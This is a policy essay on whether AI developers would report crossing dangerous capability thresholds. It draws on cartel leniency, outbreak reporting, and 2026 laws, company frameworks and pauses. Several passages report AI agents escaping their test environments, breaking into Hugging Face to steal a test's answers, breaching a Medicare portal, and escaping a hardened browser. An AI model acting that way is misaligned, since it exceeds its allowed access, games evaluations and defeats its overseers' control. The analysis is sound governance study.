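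The largest difference from a cartel is that only one firm may know about a crossing, so it has no partner who might confess first. If each of five cartel members has an independent 10 percent chance of confessing, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one will. A firm acting alone has a reason to confess only if inspectors, employees or spies might expose it, so an AI leniency program would depend on outside detection much more than a cartel program does. Cloud providers and outside evaluators could provide some of that detection if the rules gave them a reason to report what they know.

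Heavier penalties for concealment can make up for weak detection, but only up to a point. In the starting case, reporting leaves the leader 45 units worse off. If the chance of discovery is 10 percent, the penalty has to reach 450 units to offset that, the equivalent of almost four years of lead. A company cannot pay more than it has, and a concealed system might do more damage than any company could pay for. Very large penalties also punish companies that honestly misread a vague threshold. Prison for an executive who knowingly signs a false report would add deterrence without bankrupting the company, though prosecutors would have to prove that the executive knew the report was false.

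### What disease outbreaks show

Health officials have faced the problem of costly reports for much longer than AI regulators have. In 1991 Peru reported an outbreak of cholera, and its neighbors immediately banned Peruvian food. *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2007) puts the loss in food sales and tourism at $790 million, far more than the epidemic cost the country in health and productivity.

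In their model, a country that detects an outbreak can report it to the World Health Organization (WHO) or keep quiet. A report brings medical help, which makes an epidemic less likely, but it also brings trade bans. The country reports if

S ≤ [p(0) − p(c)] × y,

where S is the cost of the bans, p(0) and p(c) are the chances of an epidemic without and with help, and y is the country's own loss in an epidemic. Suppose an epidemic would cost the country 100 units and help would lower its chance from 50 to 20 percent. The help is worth 30, so the country reports if the bans cost no more than that. Harm to other countries appears nowhere in the condition, just as an AI leader may ignore harm to anyone but itself.

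WHO cannot fine a country for failing to report. It also cannot get a country to report by promising unusually generous help, because once the report arrives, WHO will give only as much help as is worthwhile at that point. The country's trading partners choose their bans without consulting WHO.

In the model, restrictions on countries that have reported nothing can encourage reports. If the country in the example would lose 40 from bans after a report, it stays silent. But if suspicious neighbors already impose restrictions that make it lose 15, a report adds only 25 to its losses, and the country makes it. Better tests can discourage reports, because they make a positive result more alarming, which increases the bans, and silence more reassuring, which reduces the earlier restrictions. If the loss from bans rose to 45 and the loss from earlier restrictions fell to 10, a report would add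 35 and the country would stay silent. More accurate tests for crossings could also discourage reports if rivals reacted more strongly to each report and the penalty for silence stayed the same.

The published version, *Incentives for reporting infectious disease outbreaks* (2011), adds that informal surveillance is less likely to discourage disclosure. A government gains little by hiding an outbreak that local newspapers are about to report.

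The outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease, showed how much harm a delay in reporting can do. The first cases appeared in China in November 2002, but the government did not report them to WHO until February 11, 2003, according to *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags*. The disease eventually infected more than 8,000 people in 29 countries. WHO's members then revised the International Health Regulations, which since June 2007 have required countries to report events of international concern within 72 hours of detecting them. The revised rules also let WHO act on unofficial reports and ask governments to confirm them. That could save time, because *Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications* found that non-governmental sources had made outbreaks public about ten days before governments, on average.

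It is doubtful that the new duty made governments more candid. Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues (2016), in *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*, compared 347 outbreaks from before and after the rules took effect. Afterwards, an undiscovered outbreak was about 1.8 times as likely to be discovered on any given day. News of outbreaks reached the public at only 1.18 times the earlier rate, a difference that was not statistically significant. The rules may have contributed little even to the faster discovery, since the improvement is larger when the dividing line is 2005, two years before they applied. The study also counts news from any source, so it does not isolate when governments chose to report.

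*Concealing Disease* looked at willingness more directly and found that governments' reluctance to report, as well as their inability, delayed reports between 1996 and 2014. Ability still matters. In *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* (Talwar, Griffith and colleagues, 2026), half of the 56 field epidemiologists surveyed rated a lack of staff as a high-impact barrier. But the survey and interviews also revealed fears about economic harm and reputation. The percentages are rough because the respondents were volunteers, but these epidemiologists do the reporting and are well placed to see what delays it.

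In November 2021, South African scientists announced that they had found the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus. Within days, dozens of countries had banned travel from southern Africa. UN News' *COVID-19* quotes WHO's director-general as saying that South Africa and Botswana were "being penalized by others for doing the right thing." In *South Africa's response to travel restrictions imposed by several countries* (2021), the South African foreign ministry (DIRCO) called the bans "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing." The ministry complained that other countries had also found new variants, in cases with no recent links to southern Africa, and had met a very different reaction.

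The regulations already barred governments from restricting travel more than necessary. Four years earlier, *Provoking Barriers* (Worsnop, 2017) had identified the weakness of such rules, which is that states hide outbreaks because other states cannot credibly promise restraint once the news is out. An AI leader's rivals would likewise struggle to promise credibly that they wouldn't exploit its report. The travel bans also fell on a country that had searched unusually hard for variants, much as a pause would fall first on the developer with the most thorough tests.

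South Africa still reported the Omicron variant. Its scientists shared their findings quickly and openly, according to SAMRC, the country's medical research council. A government that wanted to hide the variant would have had to silence them. Officials feared that the travel bans would deter other countries from reporting, according to Inquirer News' *South Africa dismayed at 'punishment' for honesty over Omicron variant*. That fear is reasonable, but nobody has shown how many later reports the bans delayed or prevented.

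### Confidential notice and help for reporters

Travel bans follow a report because everyone hears about it. A developer could instead notify a neutral body, which would confirm the crossing and tell every developer to stop without saying which one had crossed. If five companies took part, each one that had not reported would have four suspects, but if only two states took part, the one that had not reported would know that the other had.

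Part of WHO's own reporting system is confidential. By the end of 2011, WHO had used a secure website to post 24 events that the United States had reported, including cases of botulism and an oil spill, according to *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011*. When reports are this varied, a new one need not cause alarm. But other countries can't protect themselves from a dangerous outbreak they don't know about, and rivals can't join a matched pause unless they are ordered to stop. Confidential notice also requires a body that none of the parties can bribe, hack or control.

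Compensation changes the other side of the condition by making a report more valuable. In the starting case with a 20 percent chance of discovery, the leader loses 45 by reporting and expects to lose 20 by hiding. A payment worth 25, or two and a half months of lead, would make up the difference.

Meningitis reporting in Africa offers some evidence that such rewards work. After an outbreak among pilgrims to Mecca in 1987, Saudi Arabia began requiring visitors to be vaccinated, which gave African governments a reason not to report cases. From 1996, a new international program supplied subsidized vaccine to countries whose reported cases passed a set level. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) studied reports from 54 countries. Relative to the earlier trend, the share of countries reporting any cases fell by 5 percentage points a year under the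 Saudi rule and rose by about 6 points a year under the vaccine program. Reports of measles, which neither policy covered, showed no similar changes in trend.

The fall was steepest outside the "meningitis belt", the group of countries with a history of large outbreaks. Countries in the belt could hardly have claimed to have no cases. Laxminarayan and colleagues caution that a study of this kind cannot prove cause. WHO also standardized its reporting methods when the vaccine program began, which could also have raised reporting. But better methods should have helped most inside the belt, and the rise was larger outside it, so the vaccine probably contributed.

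Vaccine has an advantage over cash as a reward for reporting an outbreak, because it is most useful to a country that really has one. Paying AI developers cash for reporting that they had crossed a threshold would tempt them to raise false alarms, or even to hurry towards the threshold. Help useful mainly to a developer with a dangerous model would tempt them less. For example, a government could lend specialists in biological weapons to test the model, or guards and engineers to protect its weights.

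Shared safety research could do more by shortening the pause. If it cut six months to three, the leader in the starting case would save 30 units. But laggards may know little that the leader doesn't, and joint work could teach them how the leader's system works. They might also promise help in advance and then send only a few junior researchers once the leader had stopped. Requiring every developer to pay into a fund before anyone crosses the threshold would solve that problem, because they would have already handed over the money.

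### Employees as informants and as opponents of a pause

Even when only one firm knows about a crossing, many people inside it know, and any of them can inform the regulator, as a cartel member can in a price-fixing case. Suppose each employee who knows has a 0.1 percent chance of informing the regulator in any month. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one informs within six months is about 70 percent. If only 20 know, it is 11 percent. A developer can therefore protect a secret by telling fewer people, though that makes it harder for its researchers to work together. The calculation assumes that employees act independently, but they share an employer, friends and often a view of the race.

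Legal protection makes each employee more likely to report. It should cover good-faith reports that turn out to be wrong, since one employee can rarely prove that a model has crossed a threshold. It should also override confidentiality agreements for reports to the regulator. Even so, an employee who reports may never work at a frontier company again, so a large reward may be more persuasive than protection from dismissal. Angelucci and Han, who study self-reporting of corporate crime, note that reporting programs aimed at employees are rare, while those aimed at firms often shield employees from punishment as well.

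Pay, however, discourages reporting, because many AI researchers hold shares in their employers. An engineer with $4 million in shares who expects a pause to cut their value by a quarter stands to lose $1 million by exposing a crossing. The same engineer also has a reason to argue against reporting it in the first place.

The forum essay *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* describes how this could stop a company from pausing at all. A halt would most affect the people who train the most capable models. They have high status and long-standing connections, and they could threaten to join a rival that was still working. Such a threat can be powerful. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, most of the staff said they would leave for Microsoft, and he returned within days. The essay's author admits to knowing almost nothing about how the companies govern themselves,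 but the incentive is plausible.

Departures would also increase the leader's loss from a pause. If engineers who left gave rivals two extra months of progress, the leader in the starting case would lose another 20 units. The essay suggests warning staff when a pause is likely, planning other work for them, and offering paid leave to those who are unhappy. One commenter proposes that companies pay staff mainly in money that keeps its value during a pause, and another proposes that they buy back shares. Each of these measures would cost a good deal, and buybacks would be hard for a company that needs its cash for chips. Assigning everyone a second job in safety research before a crossing seems the cheapest option, and it might shorten the pause. A matched pause would also help, because engineers could not escape it by moving to another company bound by it.

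As AI takes over more of the research, fewer people at a company may need to know about each advance. There would then be fewer engineers who could block a pause by threatening to quit, but also fewer who could reveal that the company had secretly crossed the threshold for a pause.

### When no court can impose the penalty

Between states, lighter terms for those that report are a much weaker incentive, because they matter only if the full penalty is likely. No court can order a major power to stop its AI work for a year. Other states can restart their own programs, cut off trade in chips or, in the extreme case that *The Closing Window* discusses, use military force, but each of these responses also harms the states that carry it out.

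Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, model an agreement that developers can enforce without a court. Two developers can promise to take precautions, and the promise holds only if both make it. If one then breaks it, the other can slow the cheat down, but doing so also slows its own development. Neither can punish a developer that never promised. When skipping precautions makes development 1.5 times as fast and the chance of disaster is between 33 and 78 percent, everyone would be better off if all were careful, but without promises, carelessness spreads because it brings individual developers more success. Promises backed by punishment reduce carelessness in that range and leave developers free to move fast when the risk is low.

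This works between states only if a rival can see a state cheating and slow it down. Export controls might slow a state that relied on foreign chips, but would do little to slow one that made its own. The developers in the model can see each other's choices, so the model doesn't cover a state that hides a crossing. *The Closing Window* gives a more optimistic account of enforcement, arguing that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably also be worried enough to act against a state that cheats. That seems more likely just after a frightening incident than after several quiet years under a treaty.

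The weaker the penalties for hiding a crossing, the larger the rewards for reporting it must be. Suppose a state would lose 45 by reporting a crossing, but only 30 if other states caught it hiding one. Even if discovery were certain, the state would need help worth at least 15 to report. With a 50 percent chance of discovery, it would need 30. The vaccine program did something similar without the power to punish anyone, but its donors were helping countries that did not threaten them, while an AI leader's rivals would have to help the state they most feared.

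Whistleblowers are also less dependable between states, since a government can imprison an official who talks to a foreign power, and few officials would consider that a public service. Pasechnik's defection exposed the Soviet biological weapons program only after fourteen years. A neutral body like WHO that could act on unofficial reports would at least give such people an alternative to an enemy's intelligence service. *The Closing Window* recommends that the United States and China routinely exchange information on their internal AI capabilities and the locations of major data centers. Each would then already have a rough idea of the other's progress, so a report of a crossing would reveal less.

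## What developers and governments have promised and done

As of December 2026, no law, treaty or company policy requires a developer to report crossing a threshold and requires its rivals to stop in response. Existing laws mostly require developers to report accidents, and most pauses so far have been voluntary.

### What the law asks developers to report

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to TensorFeed, it covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they must tell an authority within 24 hours.

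The law lists four kinds of incident. Three involve harm: death or injury after someone steals a model's weights, death or injury after the developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophe. In the fourth, a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely and outside a test designed to provoke such deception. A model passing a weapons test in a laboratory is not one of these incidents.

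Another clause comes closer to a duty to report crossings. It requires large developers to send the same office summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their own internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This is a weak form of the fixed-date report, because the developer chooses both the method and the timetable. SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the fine is at most $1 million per violation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, which is more than two million times the maximum fine for one violation.

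The law may also fail to cover some of the most important models, since Kaplan says most of Anthropic's 2026 releases fell below 10^26 operations.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, will require developers to report a safety incident to the state within 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have barred them from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated the ban's removal.

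The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws that requires a report merely because a model crosses a threshold. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model reaches the level at which the law presumes "systemic risk", or after learning that it will. But that level is 10^25 operations of training compute, which measures a model's scale rather than any dangerous ability, and frontier models have generally been above it for years.

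A code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, adds deadlines for reporting incidents, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms. Signatories also promise to go on developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. That is a conditional pause, but the developer sets the criteria and decides whether the model meets them. The Commission can restrict a model's access to the market, and since August 2026 it can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

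OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company complies with the Californian and European rules. Its risk assessments cover models deployed externally, and internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. Under such a framework, the company in the opening case might have nothing to assess until it prepared to release its model. OpenAI has also promised to consider at least every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need updating, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they more than triple in six months.

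### Two agreements from September 2026

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. The companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of this.

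The reports in this system go to a company's own directors. None of the four layers requires a company to tell the government or a competitor about a threshold crossing, or to stop work. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and they could agree on common thresholds at those meetings. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties.

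Three days earlier, the United States and China had announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported. Neither government's statement included a deadline for reporting or a requirement to stop any activity. The two sides also scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, but it is unclear whether it took place. An incident channel could still be a useful start, because officials who already use it to discuss accidents could also use it to report that a threshold had been crossed.

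Both leading American companies have asked for stricter rules at home. Amodei's November essay calls for a risk assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and for the government to have the power to block either step. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published in September, Lehane (2026) declared OpenAI's support for mandatory national regulation based on capabilities. These requests place little burden on the companies until Congress acts, but a leader that expects the same law to bind its rivals has a real reason to want it.

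### What the companies promised themselves

Anthropic's original safety policy committed it to pause if its models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards, regardless of what competitors did. The company narrowed that commitment in February 2026 (Axios, *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, 2026). It now promises to delay a dangerous model only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" (quoted in Atlas Daily, *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*).

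Kaplan told Time that stopping alone would help nobody if competitors kept going. The revised policy added that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. In June, Anthropic again argued that a unilateral pause would mostly hand the lead to someone else, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*.

A developer far ahead of its rivals can pause without losing its lead, but the leading American companies are usually so close together that Anthropic's promise to delay may seldom apply. The promise depends on Anthropic having a significant lead, and Anthropic itself decides whether it does. If a rival reported that it had also crossed the threshold, the report could release Anthropic from its delay by showing that the rival was close.

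OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes a firmer promise. It sets two levels of danger, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified the safeguards and security controls that level requires.

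OpenAI's finding on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold goes to an internal safety group, which makes recommendations. The company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI publishes its results for "major deployments", so it need not disclose that a model has crossed a threshold if it never deploys that model.

OpenAI's framework also allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

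Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) comes closest to a company duty to notify. It says that Google will aim to share information with governments if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, but the word "aim" leaves the company a good deal of discretion.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Who receives it, and when | What must stop |
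|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Incidents, plus regular summaries of internal risk | California, within 15 days or 24 hours; summaries usually every three months | Nothing |
| RAISE Act | Incidents | New York, within 72 hours | Nothing |
| EU AI Act and code | 10^25 operations of training compute; incidents | European Commission, within two weeks; incidents within 2 to 15 days | Under the code, work whose risk the developer judges unacceptable |
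| White House accord | Findings of internal teams and auditors | The company's own board, no deadline | Nothing |
| US–China channel | Incidents | The other government, no published deadline | Nothing |
| OpenAI's framework | A model reaching High or Critical | An internal group; the public at major deployments | Development at Critical, until OpenAI specifies safeguards |
| Anthropic's policy since February | Risk reports on its models | The public, at intervals | A dangerous model, while Anthropic thinks its lead is significant |

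The clauses about rivals in Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies do the opposite of a matched pause, because they can free each company from its own restrictions when a rival makes progress.

### A statement, and stops that officials imposed

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development.

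The statement was easy for a leader to sign because it did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers and said they wanted to be able to pause later, with a third party to support it, rather than pause now.

The government imposed the nearest thing to a matched stop that summer. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials then decided that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had capabilities similar to those that had triggered the restrictions on Anthropic, and OpenAI had to delay the full release and split the model into restricted tiers.

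Two competitors faced restrictions as each reached roughly the same level, which resembles the separate pauses described earlier. But these restrictions covered only access to finished models, so both companies could keep training new ones. The administration also published few rules, so a developer could not know in advance what result would lead to a restriction or how long it would last. That uncertainty gives developers a reason to show officials as little as possible.

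### The pauses of 2026

Companies also stopped some work on their own initiative.

| Company and dates | What prompted the stop | What stopped | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two weeks in the summer | The Hugging Face break-in | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | August 18 |
| OpenAI, from August 7 | Signs that its Astra model might be Critical | Astra work that fell short of new security rules | August 7 |
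| OpenAI, until August 28 | Both of the above | Its largest reinforcement learning run | August 18 |
| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | A research model reached the internet | Training and testing of its most capable models | Within a week |
| Anthropic, at least six weeks, until January | No incident, according to Amodei | Pretraining of its next model | November 30 |

The first pause seems to have ended before OpenAI announced it, since OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes smaller training jobs as already under way. A rival that would have stopped if OpenAI stopped had no chance to respond during the two-week pause. Fudenberg and Koh studied this kind of delay in *Racing to Ruin*, where late news of a stop can keep both firms racing.

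The September pause followed a second escape. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face incident had proved insufficient. In its November post *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI gives the dates of the pause and says that frontier training now runs without live internet access. During the pause, OpenAI also delayed the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quoted Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorized behavior.

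Rivals did not stop with OpenAI in August. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic had argued in a 186-page risk report days before the August 18 announcement that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. On September 11, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. No joint pause followed. Antitrust risk may be one reason, and both companies were also preparing to go public. Heath (2026) wrote in *Will Anthropic slow down?* that a similar announcement by a listed company would probably have moved its share price sharply.

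Research continued during Anthropic's pretraining delay in November, and Lifland and his colleagues expect the delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Amodei announced at the same time an experiment that may matter more, in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. If Anthropic kept waiting 14 days for each model throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, Lifland expects this would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

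The two-week waiting period would also give a developer with a duty to notify time to test the model and report the result before the model began to speed up work on its successor. Anthropic's experiment doesn't include such a report.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the company's temporary slowdowns a good first step but told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". The Next Web reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought pacing should give a developer enough time to meet a safety standard rather than set a fixed delay. Toner's approach makes better use of the time, but rivals would find it harder to match a pause of unpredictable length.

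### OpenAI's "Critical" rating of Astra

The closest real test of whether a developer will report crossing a capability threshold came in August 2026. On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded from internal tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It told the public the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), without waiting until it was sure, although its framework did not require an announcement before release.

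Under the framework, a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

On a strict reading, the framework then required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI instead set stricter security rules and paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet them. By August 18, some Astra training met the rules and was going ahead, while a significant number of other jobs remained paused.

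This may still have complied with the framework's text. The halt lasts only until OpenAI has *specified* the safeguards, and OpenAI announced its new security rules along with the finding. The framework also requires that safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk during development, but OpenAI's leadership decides what is sufficient. An outsider would have had trouble proving a breach, because OpenAI wrote the promise, interpreted it and judged its own compliance.

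OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Eleven days after the finding, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting it.

On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). In one test, Astra had built a chain of attacks that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. Two days later, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, which it called its most capable broad release so far, but limited the strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers. The company said its safeguards now reduced the risk enough, citing better resistance to misuse and monitoring that could stop unauthorized actions. In tests that tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent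 for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

The release came 27 days after the first warning. Even if OpenAI had stopped all its work for those 27 days and rivals had gained a day for each, it would have lost about 9 units in the starting case, less than the 15 it gained by stopping. It would therefore have had no reason to hide the crossing, even if nobody could have discovered it. Its actual loss was probably smaller because much of the work continued, although OpenAI also took on monitoring that adds roughly 20 percent to the cost of the computation it covers.

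This crossing was easy to report for two other reasons. OpenAI was about to release the model, so customers and outside testers would soon have seen what it could do. A high cyber rating also helps sell a model to companies that want to find their own weaknesses before attackers do, whereas a finding that a model could coach terrorists would bring far fewer customers. On November 5 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version tuned for security work, to selected customers and rated it Critical too. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model produced working attacks for 948 known flaws in Linux, against 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

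Rivals learned that Astra might be Critical while OpenAI was still working on the safeguards, which is when a matched pause would have begun. Anthropic did not pause, and around the day OpenAI confirmed the rating, it released updated versions of Fable and Mythos, partly to answer complaints about cost and about refusals of legitimate requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic broke no promise, because "Critical" is a category in OpenAI's framework and no agreement required other developers to act on it. Rivals would have to agree on what counts as crossing the same threshold before they could match a pause.

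The threshold also can no longer stop most work at OpenAI. Once the company has specified safeguards for Critical models, the halt no longer applies to the next one, and the 2025 framework has no higher level. OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) supported both ratings on December 1, almost three months after GPT-6 Astra's release. With safeguards off, both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, though the network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra access.

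Anthropic's report of its own crossing in November went to investors, which may help explain its candor. A company about to sell shares can face large claims if it hides an important risk from buyers, and those claims could far exceed SB 53's $1 million penalty. But a duty to investors protects the value of their shares. It doesn't ensure that a regulator learns of the crossing in time to act, and it does nothing to make a rival stop.

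### Late news of incidents

OpenAI announced Astra's possible crossing within a day, but news of incidents involving its agents has taken much longer to come out. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the Australian government learned of the breach only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June.

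A delay of three months can mean that a company kept quiet or that it did not know. A duty to report within 72 hours of discovery achieves little if discovery takes months. The Hugging Face case points to late discovery. Nolan reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own tests, and had already gone to the police. OpenAI's monitoring at the time did not cover all training and testing in which models could use tools.

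Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. The public learned of those warnings through the press, after the damage had occurred.

Incidents are a poor guide to how a developer would handle a model crossing a threshold. An incident often has a victim, who may notice it and call the police. When a model crosses a threshold in a laboratory, nobody outside is harmed or has a reason to look. Incidents also embarrass a company without necessarily reducing its lead, whereas a crossing can be flattering and still force a pause. Slow reporting of incidents suggests that companies' own systems for noticing and passing on bad news were not working well in 2026, but it doesn't prove that a company would hide a crossing.

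### Crossings that nobody has reported

There is no confirmed case of a developer knowingly hiding a crossing. This is limited evidence of honesty, because outsiders couldn't tell a developer that had successfully hidden a crossing from one with nothing to report. Suppose each secret has a 5 percent chance of leaking in any month, as in the earlier example. If three developers had each been hiding a crossing for six months, the chance that none of the secrets had leaked would be about 40 percent.

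The reported cases don't show what share of threshold crossings developers report, because nobody knows how many went unreported. Astra's rating became public because OpenAI chose to announce it, and the crossings most likely to appear in the record are those that developers can report with little harm to themselves.

In the Hugging Face attack, an unreleased OpenAI research model and GPT-5.6 Sol together found an unknown flaw, reached the internet and broke into another company's systems to steal the answers to a test. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought this might already have met OpenAI's definition of Critical. OpenAI had not confirmed whether it did. The company said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted researchers' access to it. In September, OpenAI called Astra the first model it had designated Critical.

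Both statements can be true. The definition refers to "many" hardened systems or to new strategies against hardened targets, and one break-in with stolen credentials may meet neither condition. OpenAI may also have shut the model down before finishing the tests that would have shown whether it met the definition, which would have been sensible with a dangerous prototype. But the company never meant to release the model, so its framework did not clearly require it to publish a rating. If the agents had stayed inside their test environment, outsiders would probably not have known there was a model to rate.
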